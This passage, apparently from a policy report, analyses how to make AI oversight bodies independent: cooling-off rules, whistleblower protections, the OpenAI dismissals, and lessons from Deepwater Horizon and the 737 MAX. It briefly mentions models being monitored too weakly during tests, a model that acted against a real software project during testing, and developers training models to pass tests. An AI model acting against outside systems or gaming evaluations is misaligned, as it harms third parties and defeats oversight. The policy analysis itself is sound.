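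None of this shows that anyone did a developer a favour, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many testers have moved. Evidence from other agencies is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those interested in private jobs were generally tougher, apparently because tough cases showed their skill. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

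The prospect of a job in industry could make an AI tester more rigorous or more lenient. Finding a serious flaw in a famous model makes a tester more attractive to employers, including the model's developer. But a tester who has to make a close judgment about whether that model is safe enough to release may be more tempted to please a future employer. A conflict-of-interest rule therefore matters most for the staff who make such judgments.

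#### The price of a cooling-off period

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before taking certain jobs. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking paid work from that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Other senior federal officials may join a company immediately but generally cannot lobby their old agency for a year. The FRONTIER Act's sections on evaluators include no cooling-off period for officials who license evaluators or for evaluators' staff who want to join a developer.

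The bank rule would be difficult to apply to AI because there are so few developers. A tester who had worked on models from all five leading companies could not join any of them for a year. Rotating inspectors among the companies would put them in this position sooner. Many good candidates might therefore never apply, and the body would then depend even more on the developers' own experts.

The oversight body could keep paying departing testers during the waiting period. If it had 100 testers, 15 left for developers each year, and each of those 15 received $250,000 while waiting, the cost would be $3.75 million a year. That is more than a third of CAISI's current budget but less than 4 percent of the $100 million in the earlier federal draft.

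A shorter waiting period would be enough for junior staff. Testers who only run experiments could wait three months, while those who sign reports or recommend penalties would wait a year. Anyone who began talking to a developer about a job would have to say so at once and stop working on its models.

Evaluators recruited from AI companies can have a different conflict of interest, because they may still own shares in their former employer. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A former employee who still held such shares could lose more from one damaging report than a public salary would pay in several years. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audit reports to disclose the conflicts of the people involved, but it does not expressly require those people to sell their shares. Shares in a private company can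 be hard to sell quickly, so a recruit might have to avoid working on that company's models until the shares were sold.

Better pay would make strict rules easier to accept. Congress already lets bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the normal civil service scale, and the British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. A public body is unlikely to match the developers' stock awards, but higher salaries would let more experts afford to take the job, so the body could turn away candidates with serious conflicts of interest.

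## Protection for employees who report

Even an evaluator that a developer cannot dismiss may miss a problem that the developer's staff know about. Subpoenas have a similar weakness, because an overseer can only demand records it has some reason to think exist.

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, raised these warnings in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October 2026, citing The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Democrats complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. Casar could hardly have asked for records of the warnings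 without first knowing about them.

A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. An employee could have told METR whether activity in the other weeks mattered.

Insiders are useful even to regulators with strong powers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can compel documents and testimony, yet it has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012 (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

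### Complaints to an inspector general

Under the Inspector General Act, an inspector general (IG) may investigate an employee's complaint about lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste or a serious danger to the public. The IG may not reveal the employee's identity without their consent, unless doing so becomes unavoidable during the investigation. Managers may not punish the employee for complaining, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or did not care whether it was true.

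In October 2013 Sam Foote, a doctor at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to the Department of Veterans Affairs' IG that the hospital was hiding how long patients waited. Investigators checked the records of 226 patients. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official list. If the IG had only asked the hospital for its waiting times, it would have received the false ones. The IG could not, however, establish that the delays had caused the deaths Foote described.

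Katherine Mitchell, another doctor at the hospital, sent the IG a confidential complaint through a senator's office. She told Congress that managers put her on leave within days and investigated her for including patient information in the complaint. The department settled with her in 2014. The Act forbids this kind of retaliation, but an IG cannot give anyone their job back. A federal employee who wants that usually has to go to a separate agency called the Office of Special Counsel or to an appeals board. Between January 2017 and March 2022, the board had too few members to decide any appeals.

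Officials can also block a complaint before it reaches the legislature. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, which gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. The director withheld it after the Justice Department's lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress got the complaint a month after Atkinson sent it to the director, and might not have known to ask for it if Atkinson had not told its committees that it existed. An AI employee's complaint should not have to pass through the developer or the Commerce Secretary before it reaches Congress.

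The Commerce Department's inspector general already takes complaints from CAISI's staff, so a tester whose superiors suppressed a result could report it there. The Act's ban on retaliation does not cover a developer's employees, so they need a separate law.

### Rules for AI companies

| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, a federal authority, superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate | Damages, court orders and legal fees |
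| EU whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Violations of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the European AI Office, and in some cases the public | Compensation and temporary court protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious dangers and security weaknesses | Government officials, Congress or the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
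| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI law | The sponsor's summary names no recipients | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nobody | – | – | None |

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might see a problem. An engineer who finds a falsified test result may not be covered if safety is not part of her job. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The statute, as published by FindLaw, does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected reports, although that office collects developers' own incident reports. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower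 Protections*.

California's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law protects employees in every industry who report a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a superior. But it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and such dangers are common in a field with so few rules.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds users can get its new model to plan cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff know to be weak, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. Writing before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who reported this would have any protection. SB 53 might now protect the employee if the company's false statements violated it. The danger alone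 might not be enough, because the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* sets the same high threshold of casualties or damage as the FRONTIER Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no such threshold and covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

SB 53 is stronger on reports made inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on what the company has done, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees had sent their warnings through such a channel, the directors might have read them before the break-in.

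The European rules protect more kinds of people. They let an employee go public if the danger is imminent, or if the authorities have done nothing within three months (six in complicated cases). The employer then has to justify any dismissal. But these rules only protect people who report violations. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco also probably could not use them to challenge a dismissal there.

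#### What the FRONTIER Act left out

The whistleblower title of the Great American AI Act draft would have covered the whole AI industry, and employees could not have signed its protections away. Back pay would have been twice the amount lost, with interest, according to the summary from the Office of Representative Trahan. The sponsors left the title out when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act.

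ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the July text gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. This is slightly too harsh, since the bill's confidential system for incident reports accepts submissions from the public. An employee could use it, but the bill would not stop the developer from dismissing her afterwards. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect her if she reported a violation. Elsewhere, her protection would depend on the state.

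The omission is odd because Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, also sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. He may expect the separate bill to protect employees who report, but Congress has not passed it. It is unclear whether the November revision restores the title. That revision would keep evaluators inside developers, where employees would talk to them far more often, so protection would matter more.

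#### Shares and exit agreements

Double back pay may not mean much to an AI researcher whose shares are worth several times her salary. In 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign broad promises not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make any waiver of its protections unenforceable. It should also require a developer that unlawfully dismisses an employee to give her the shares she would have received if she had stayed.

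### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the previous week. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

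The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' public letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the researchers also feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

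METR may not have been the only issue. Constantin relays reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

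OpenAI has a reasonable argument about the messages, because a company under investigation needs to keep its records. But it did not say in its October statement which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have dismissed someone else for the same thing.

The newsletter post *OpenAI #8* relays Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of a similar dispute with OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2024. He says the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, but that the company told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

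An employee can rarely report anything useful without using internal information, so an employer can nearly always cite a confidentiality rule to justify dismissing her. SB 53 addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to the developer once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

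### Talking to a private evaluator

If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he talked to METR, he would struggle to bring a claim under SB 53. METR is neither a federal authority nor the Attorney General, and it had no authority over him. He would also have to show that he had told METR about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Telling the Attorney General the same facts would at least have solved the problem of whom he told.

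The other laws would not help much. California's general law also protects only reports made to a government agency or a superior. Bullock and Arnold read the federal bill as excluding reports to the media and watchdog groups. An employee might argue that an evaluator the company invited in counts as part of the company, but a court could easily disagree. The European rules would protect a report to the AI Office, and perhaps to an expert the office had appointed to test a model, but probably not a private conversation with METR.

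This gap would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because a very large developer could dismiss an employee for answering its licensed evaluator candidly. The developer might have to pay a fine for obstruction, but the bill would give the employee no remedy.

A statute could protect anyone who gives information about the work under examination to an evaluator who is licensed or whom the developer has invited in. The evaluator should have to keep the same secrecy as a government tester and pass serious warnings to the oversight body. Developers may object that an evaluator could also work for a competitor. A ban on using the information for any other client would reduce that risk, and employees could still go to the oversight body directly.

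### Trade secrets and a secure channel

Bullock and Arnold warn that under a broad whistleblower law, a disgruntled employee might hand technical secrets to a competitor and claim protection. They support the federal bill partly because it protects only reports made to government officials or inside the company. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention dangers that are legal.

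Employees can usually report a problem without taking confidential files. Suppose an engineer learns that her company left a bad test result out of its report to the oversight body. From her own phone, she tells the body when the test took place, which team ran it and where the company keeps the log. An official with a duty of secrecy then uses the body's right of access to demand the log. Until then the log stays at the company, and nobody has to copy a model's weights.

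The oversight body's demand for records could expose the employee who reported. If only four people knew about a test, a request for that test's log would leave the company with four suspects. The body could instead request the logs of every test from the same three months, or wait for a routine inspection if the danger is not urgent.

An employee who reports should also be able to answer questions while staying anonymous. The European AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025 that allows this. In California, SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. The Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of the reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. There are so few developers that even a summary without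 names could identify someone, so the Attorney General should leave out details that only a small team would know.

A developer should remain free to dismiss an employee who copies model weights, sells information to a competitor or knowingly makes a false report.

Officials could also misuse the reporting channel. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, an Anthropic employee might reasonably fear that the department would use a warning about a model as leverage instead of fixing the problem. A statute could let employees choose between reporting to the oversight body and to a congressional committee with secure facilities, and make it a crime for anyone at either to reveal a source.

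## Whether legal independence changes how overseers behave

Researchers distinguish between formal independence, which an oversight body has on paper, and actual independence, which it has in practice, because the two can differ. A body whose head has a fixed term and strong protection from dismissal may still do whatever ministers want, while one with almost no legal protection may work for decades without interference. Studies of European regulators suggest that stronger legal protections make a regulator modestly more independent in practice, though not every study finds this effect.

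### Measuring independence

A researcher can measure formal independence by reading the statute. Many scholars use a version of a checklist by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, which includes the length of the agency head's term, the grounds for dismissal and who controls the budget.

Actual independence is much harder to measure, since nobody can record every telephone call from a minister. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, looked instead at how long regulators' chief executives kept their jobs. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 West European countries, in seven fields that included energy, medicines and food safety. They then combined two figures for each agency:

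- **Turnover:** one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. An average of five years gives 0.2.
- **Vulnerability:** the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive follows within six months.

Low turnover among chief executives counts as a sign of independence, though an obedient chief executive may also stay a long time. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 who had served at least 12 years and found little to suggest that they had been subservient.

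Agencies with more formal independence had more actual independence once the model controlled for differences between countries. But an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect. For the Greek financial regulator to be as independent as the German one, Greece would have needed both to respect the law as much as Norway does and to pass one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

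The finding is also fragile. Without the adjustments for other factors, there was almost no correlation between formal and actual independence (0.03). When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant.

The study leaves out much that matters for an AI oversight body. It measured independence from politicians but not from companies. It also provides little evidence on budget control, because its index gave that question a weight of 0.16, compared with 1.52 for whether the head may hold another public post.

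In the individual cases, governments seldom dismissed an agency's chief executive outright. They more often declined to reappoint one, as happened to the head of Portugal's competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state utilities. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the government, so an AI body's head should serve a single long term, as the Comptroller General does.

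### Studies that disagree

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Regulators tended to be more independent if they were older, belonged to European networks of regulators, or worked in countries where several parties had to agree before the government could act. Hanretty and Koop also found that agencies were more independent where more parties could block a decision, but an agency's age made no difference in their data.

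Maggetti also suggested that regulators heavily dependent on the industry may find it easier to resist politicians. An AI institute that became independent of its parent department by relying on developers for access, staff and computing would lose more than it gained, yet it would score as very independent on a measure like Hanretty and Koop's.

A strong founding statute may not protect a regulator for long. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022) describe in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* how European politicians set up independent regulators for markets such as energy and communications and later politicised them.

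Even real independence may not improve results. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. Those are distant measures, however, since a competition authority could break up several cartels without noticeably changing the inflation rate.

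### The problem of cause

Governments that respect overseers may also write stronger laws for them. If so, the government's attitude would explain both the law and the overseer's independence in practice, and copying the law into a country with a hostile government would achieve little. Hanretty and Koop's adjustment for the rule of law partly addresses this problem, but a national score does not measure a government's attitude toward a particular agency.

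The bias could also run the other way. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, explains that a government may give up control of a regulator because investors do not trust the government to keep its promises, and that a government they already trust has less need to. The strongest statutes might then appear where politicians are most inclined to interfere, which would make the law look ineffective even if it was working. This may partly explain the correlation of 0.03.

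Changing a rule and watching how the same people respond is more informative. The Gujarat experiment did this by randomly assigning the rules to factories. The Justice Department's dispute with its inspector general comes fairly close to an experiment, because the lawyers who had upheld the FBI's refusals reversed their advice once Congress changed the law's wording.

The rule on dismissing inspectors general had much less effect in January 2025, when the president ignored it. An access rule applies to many officials, who would have to defy their own lawyers to break it, while a dismissal rule applies only to the president, whose actions the courts have been reluctant to reverse.

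### What it takes to prove capture

A regulator that is free of ministers may still serve the industry. People allege this far more often than they prove it, according to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They propose that anyone who claims a regulator has been captured should show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it.
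2. That policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
3. That the industry deliberately worked for this change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many claims of capture show only a motive, or that a company benefited. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as evidence of capture.

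The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. The public interest is especially hard to define, though Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the statutes Congress passes could serve as one measure of it. The British and American AI institutes have no founding statutes, so a critic who suspects capture has no agreed measure to judge them by. A law that set out their duties would provide one.

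The reported halt to CAISI's publications in 2026 fails the third test, because nobody has shown that a developer asked for it. Fannie Mae comes closer, because its memos show it set out to weaken OFHEO, and it had some success in Congress. But OFHEO completed its examination, so the company captured its regulator only partially, if at all.

Legislators do not need this much proof to pass a conflict-of-interest rule, since its aim is to prevent capture, not to assign blame. They could also make capture easier to prove by requiring an AI oversight body to log its meetings with developers and every change they request to a draft report.

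### The offshore drilling regulator

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil escaped from the well. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated the rig, could write safety rules, refuse permits and inspect without warning.

President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling attributed the spill's immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors. It also found that the regulator had tried under several administrations to require companies to adopt a documented safety management system, but industry opposition delayed the rule until after the spill. The regulator also dropped a plan to collect more accident data after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about the cost. As a result, companies had no legal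 duty to report near misses.

The agency's rules also did not require a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a well is properly sealed, according to an extract from the commission's report in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The rig's crew ran the test anyway but misread the result. The agency had also approved BP's plan to set a cement plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, although a less risky option was available.

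Inspectors of deepwater rigs rarely used their power to arrive unannounced. Oil Change International's *Offshore safety inspections were compromised* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found only about three surprise inspections a year over the previous decade. The law required periodic surprise inspections, but evidently that requirement did not lead the agency to carry out many.

Understaffing explains some of this. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) reports that requests to modify wells in the New Orleans district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, and that the district had a backlog of about 400. Engineers on call at night could not safely open the agency's databases from home, so some approved requests without seeing a technical drawing. One in five drilling permits in the Gulf since 2005 included at least one exception to the normal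 rules. The inspector general found no evidence that the workload led to improper approvals, but warned that tired engineers under pressure from companies might make mistakes.

Christopher Carrigan, a researcher on regulation, doubts that the agency's double role as royalty collector and safety regulator was to blame, as many people believed. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) explains that the royalty staff who took the industry's gifts worked in a Colorado unit largely separate from the safety regulators. Carrigan puts more weight on the pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more oil. He did find that agencies with both kinds of duty perform worse on average, though perhaps because their work is harder to coordinate.

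By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry arguably captured the decision on the safety-management rule, because companies opposed the rule and the agency held back. The evidence does not show that the industry captured the whole agency.

The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended an independent safety agency inside the Interior Department, funded by industry fees and led by a director serving five or six years. The fees would probably have helped most, because the agency's budget for overseeing drilling had stayed flat or shrunk while deepwater production boomed. A director with a fixed term could not have overruled the budget office. Requiring a minimum number of surprise inspections for each rig, and letting the agency collect accident data without the budget office's approval, might have done more than the fixed term. An AI oversight body could need the same freedom to collect data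 if it wanted developers to report near misses.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate safety approvals to a manufacturer's employees and take the work back whenever it chooses. The FAA can also ground aircraft. It neither took back the work on Boeing's 737 MAX nor grounded the plane in time to prevent the two fatal crashes.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which gave a false reading in both crashes. Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny from the FAA, according to a House committee report quoted by Good Morning America. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. About 45 FAA staff supervised some 1,500 Boeing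 employees who did delegated work.

The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts. Congress shares some of the responsibility because it had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more, most recently in a law that the president signed less than a month before the first crash.

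After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, five months later.

The head of the FAA conceded that the certification system could improve but denied it was broken. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, was more troubled that Boeing and the FAA had both found the aircraft "compliant", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. If he was right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

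Congress changed some of those rules in 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. That requirement would have covered MCAS whatever Boeing called it. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature. These rules would probably have brought MCAS to FAA specialists' attention, though managers could still have overruled the specialists.

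An AI statute could likewise base a developer's reporting duties on what a model can do, and require a new assessment when further training makes an approved model more capable. To address a delay like the one after the first crash, it could set a level of estimated risk at which the overseer must either restrict a model or publish its reasons for waiting. Managers who overrule a specialist on a safety question should have to sign a written explanation. An overseer might respond by not putting estimates in writing, so the statute should also require a written estimate after every serious incident.

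### An overseer nobody can correct

Overseers can also abuse their powers. An AI oversight body with a head protected from removal, a guaranteed budget and the right to access a company's systems could pursue a grudge against one developer, or publish a wrong result and refuse to correct it. Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* that voters need someone to hold responsible is strongest against such a body.

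Complaints against American inspectors general (IGs) go to the Integrity Committee of their federal council. Most of its members are IGs themselves, and the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics each supply one. The committee can ask an IG's office with no connection to the case to investigate, normally within 150 days. The committee cannot punish anyone itself, but it then sends its findings to Congress and to whoever can discipline the IG, which for a presidential appointee is the president.

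One of these investigations concerned Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG who complained in 2026 that his department was obstructing him. After more than three years, the committee concluded in 2024 that he had misled the Senate during his confirmation about an earlier inquiry into his conduct. It also found that he had abused his authority by spending $1.4 million on a law firm's investigation of former senior colleagues. Cuffari denied wrongdoing. The committee recommended discipline, up to and including removal.

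President Biden, who had promised not to dismiss IGs, left Cuffari in his job, and President Trump kept him when dismissing other IGs in January 2025. The findings against Cuffari do not make his complaints about the department false, and he was entitled to work without interference. But his case shows that the process achieves little if the president does not act on it. A better rule for an AI body would give the president or minister 60 days to accept the recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it.

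Testing AI models can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a model acted against a real software project. A testing body should not investigate such an incident alone, because it would be judging its own precautions.

### Correction without giving developers control

The people with the strongest reason to complain about an overseer are often those it is investigating. Fannie Mae, for example, lobbied against OFHEO while OFHEO was investigating it. A developer should be able to complain, but the complaint should not stop the inquiry or give the developer any say over who reviews the complaint.

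| Control | What it can correct | How a developer could misuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Careless testing or weak security | Press for a friendly reviewer | A published rota decides who reviews whom |
| Courts | Unlawful demands and penalties | Sue to gain time | Short deadlines, with the records safe in the meantime |
| Legislative hearings | Waste, bias and poor priorities | Lobby for hostile hearings | Members may question a finding but not change it |
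| Published methods | Mistaken results | Train a model to pass the test | The overseer keeps current test questions secret |

American inspector general offices review each other's audit work, normally every three years, and the reviewer gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. A reviewer who expects a review in return may be lenient. AI institutes could instead have institutes in other countries review them, and a group of three or more could arrange the rota so that no two reviewed each other. The reviewers would need security clearances, and a government might refuse to let foreigners see its most sensitive tests. A cleared team from the national audit office could review those tests with technical help.

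Courts are better at judging whether an overseer had the right to demand something than whether its tests were sound. A judge could overturn a fine based on an obviously faulty test, but should not have to decide which of two reasonable methods better measures a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

Outside researchers are better placed to settle technical disputes, provided they can see how the overseer reached its result. The overseer could publish its scoring rules, the number of attempts it allowed, the amount of computing it used and a few sample questions. Once it stopped using the test, it could release the remaining questions, except those that would help someone cause harm. If researchers found a mistake, the overseer should have to correct the original report within a fixed time, whether or not the correction helped the developer.
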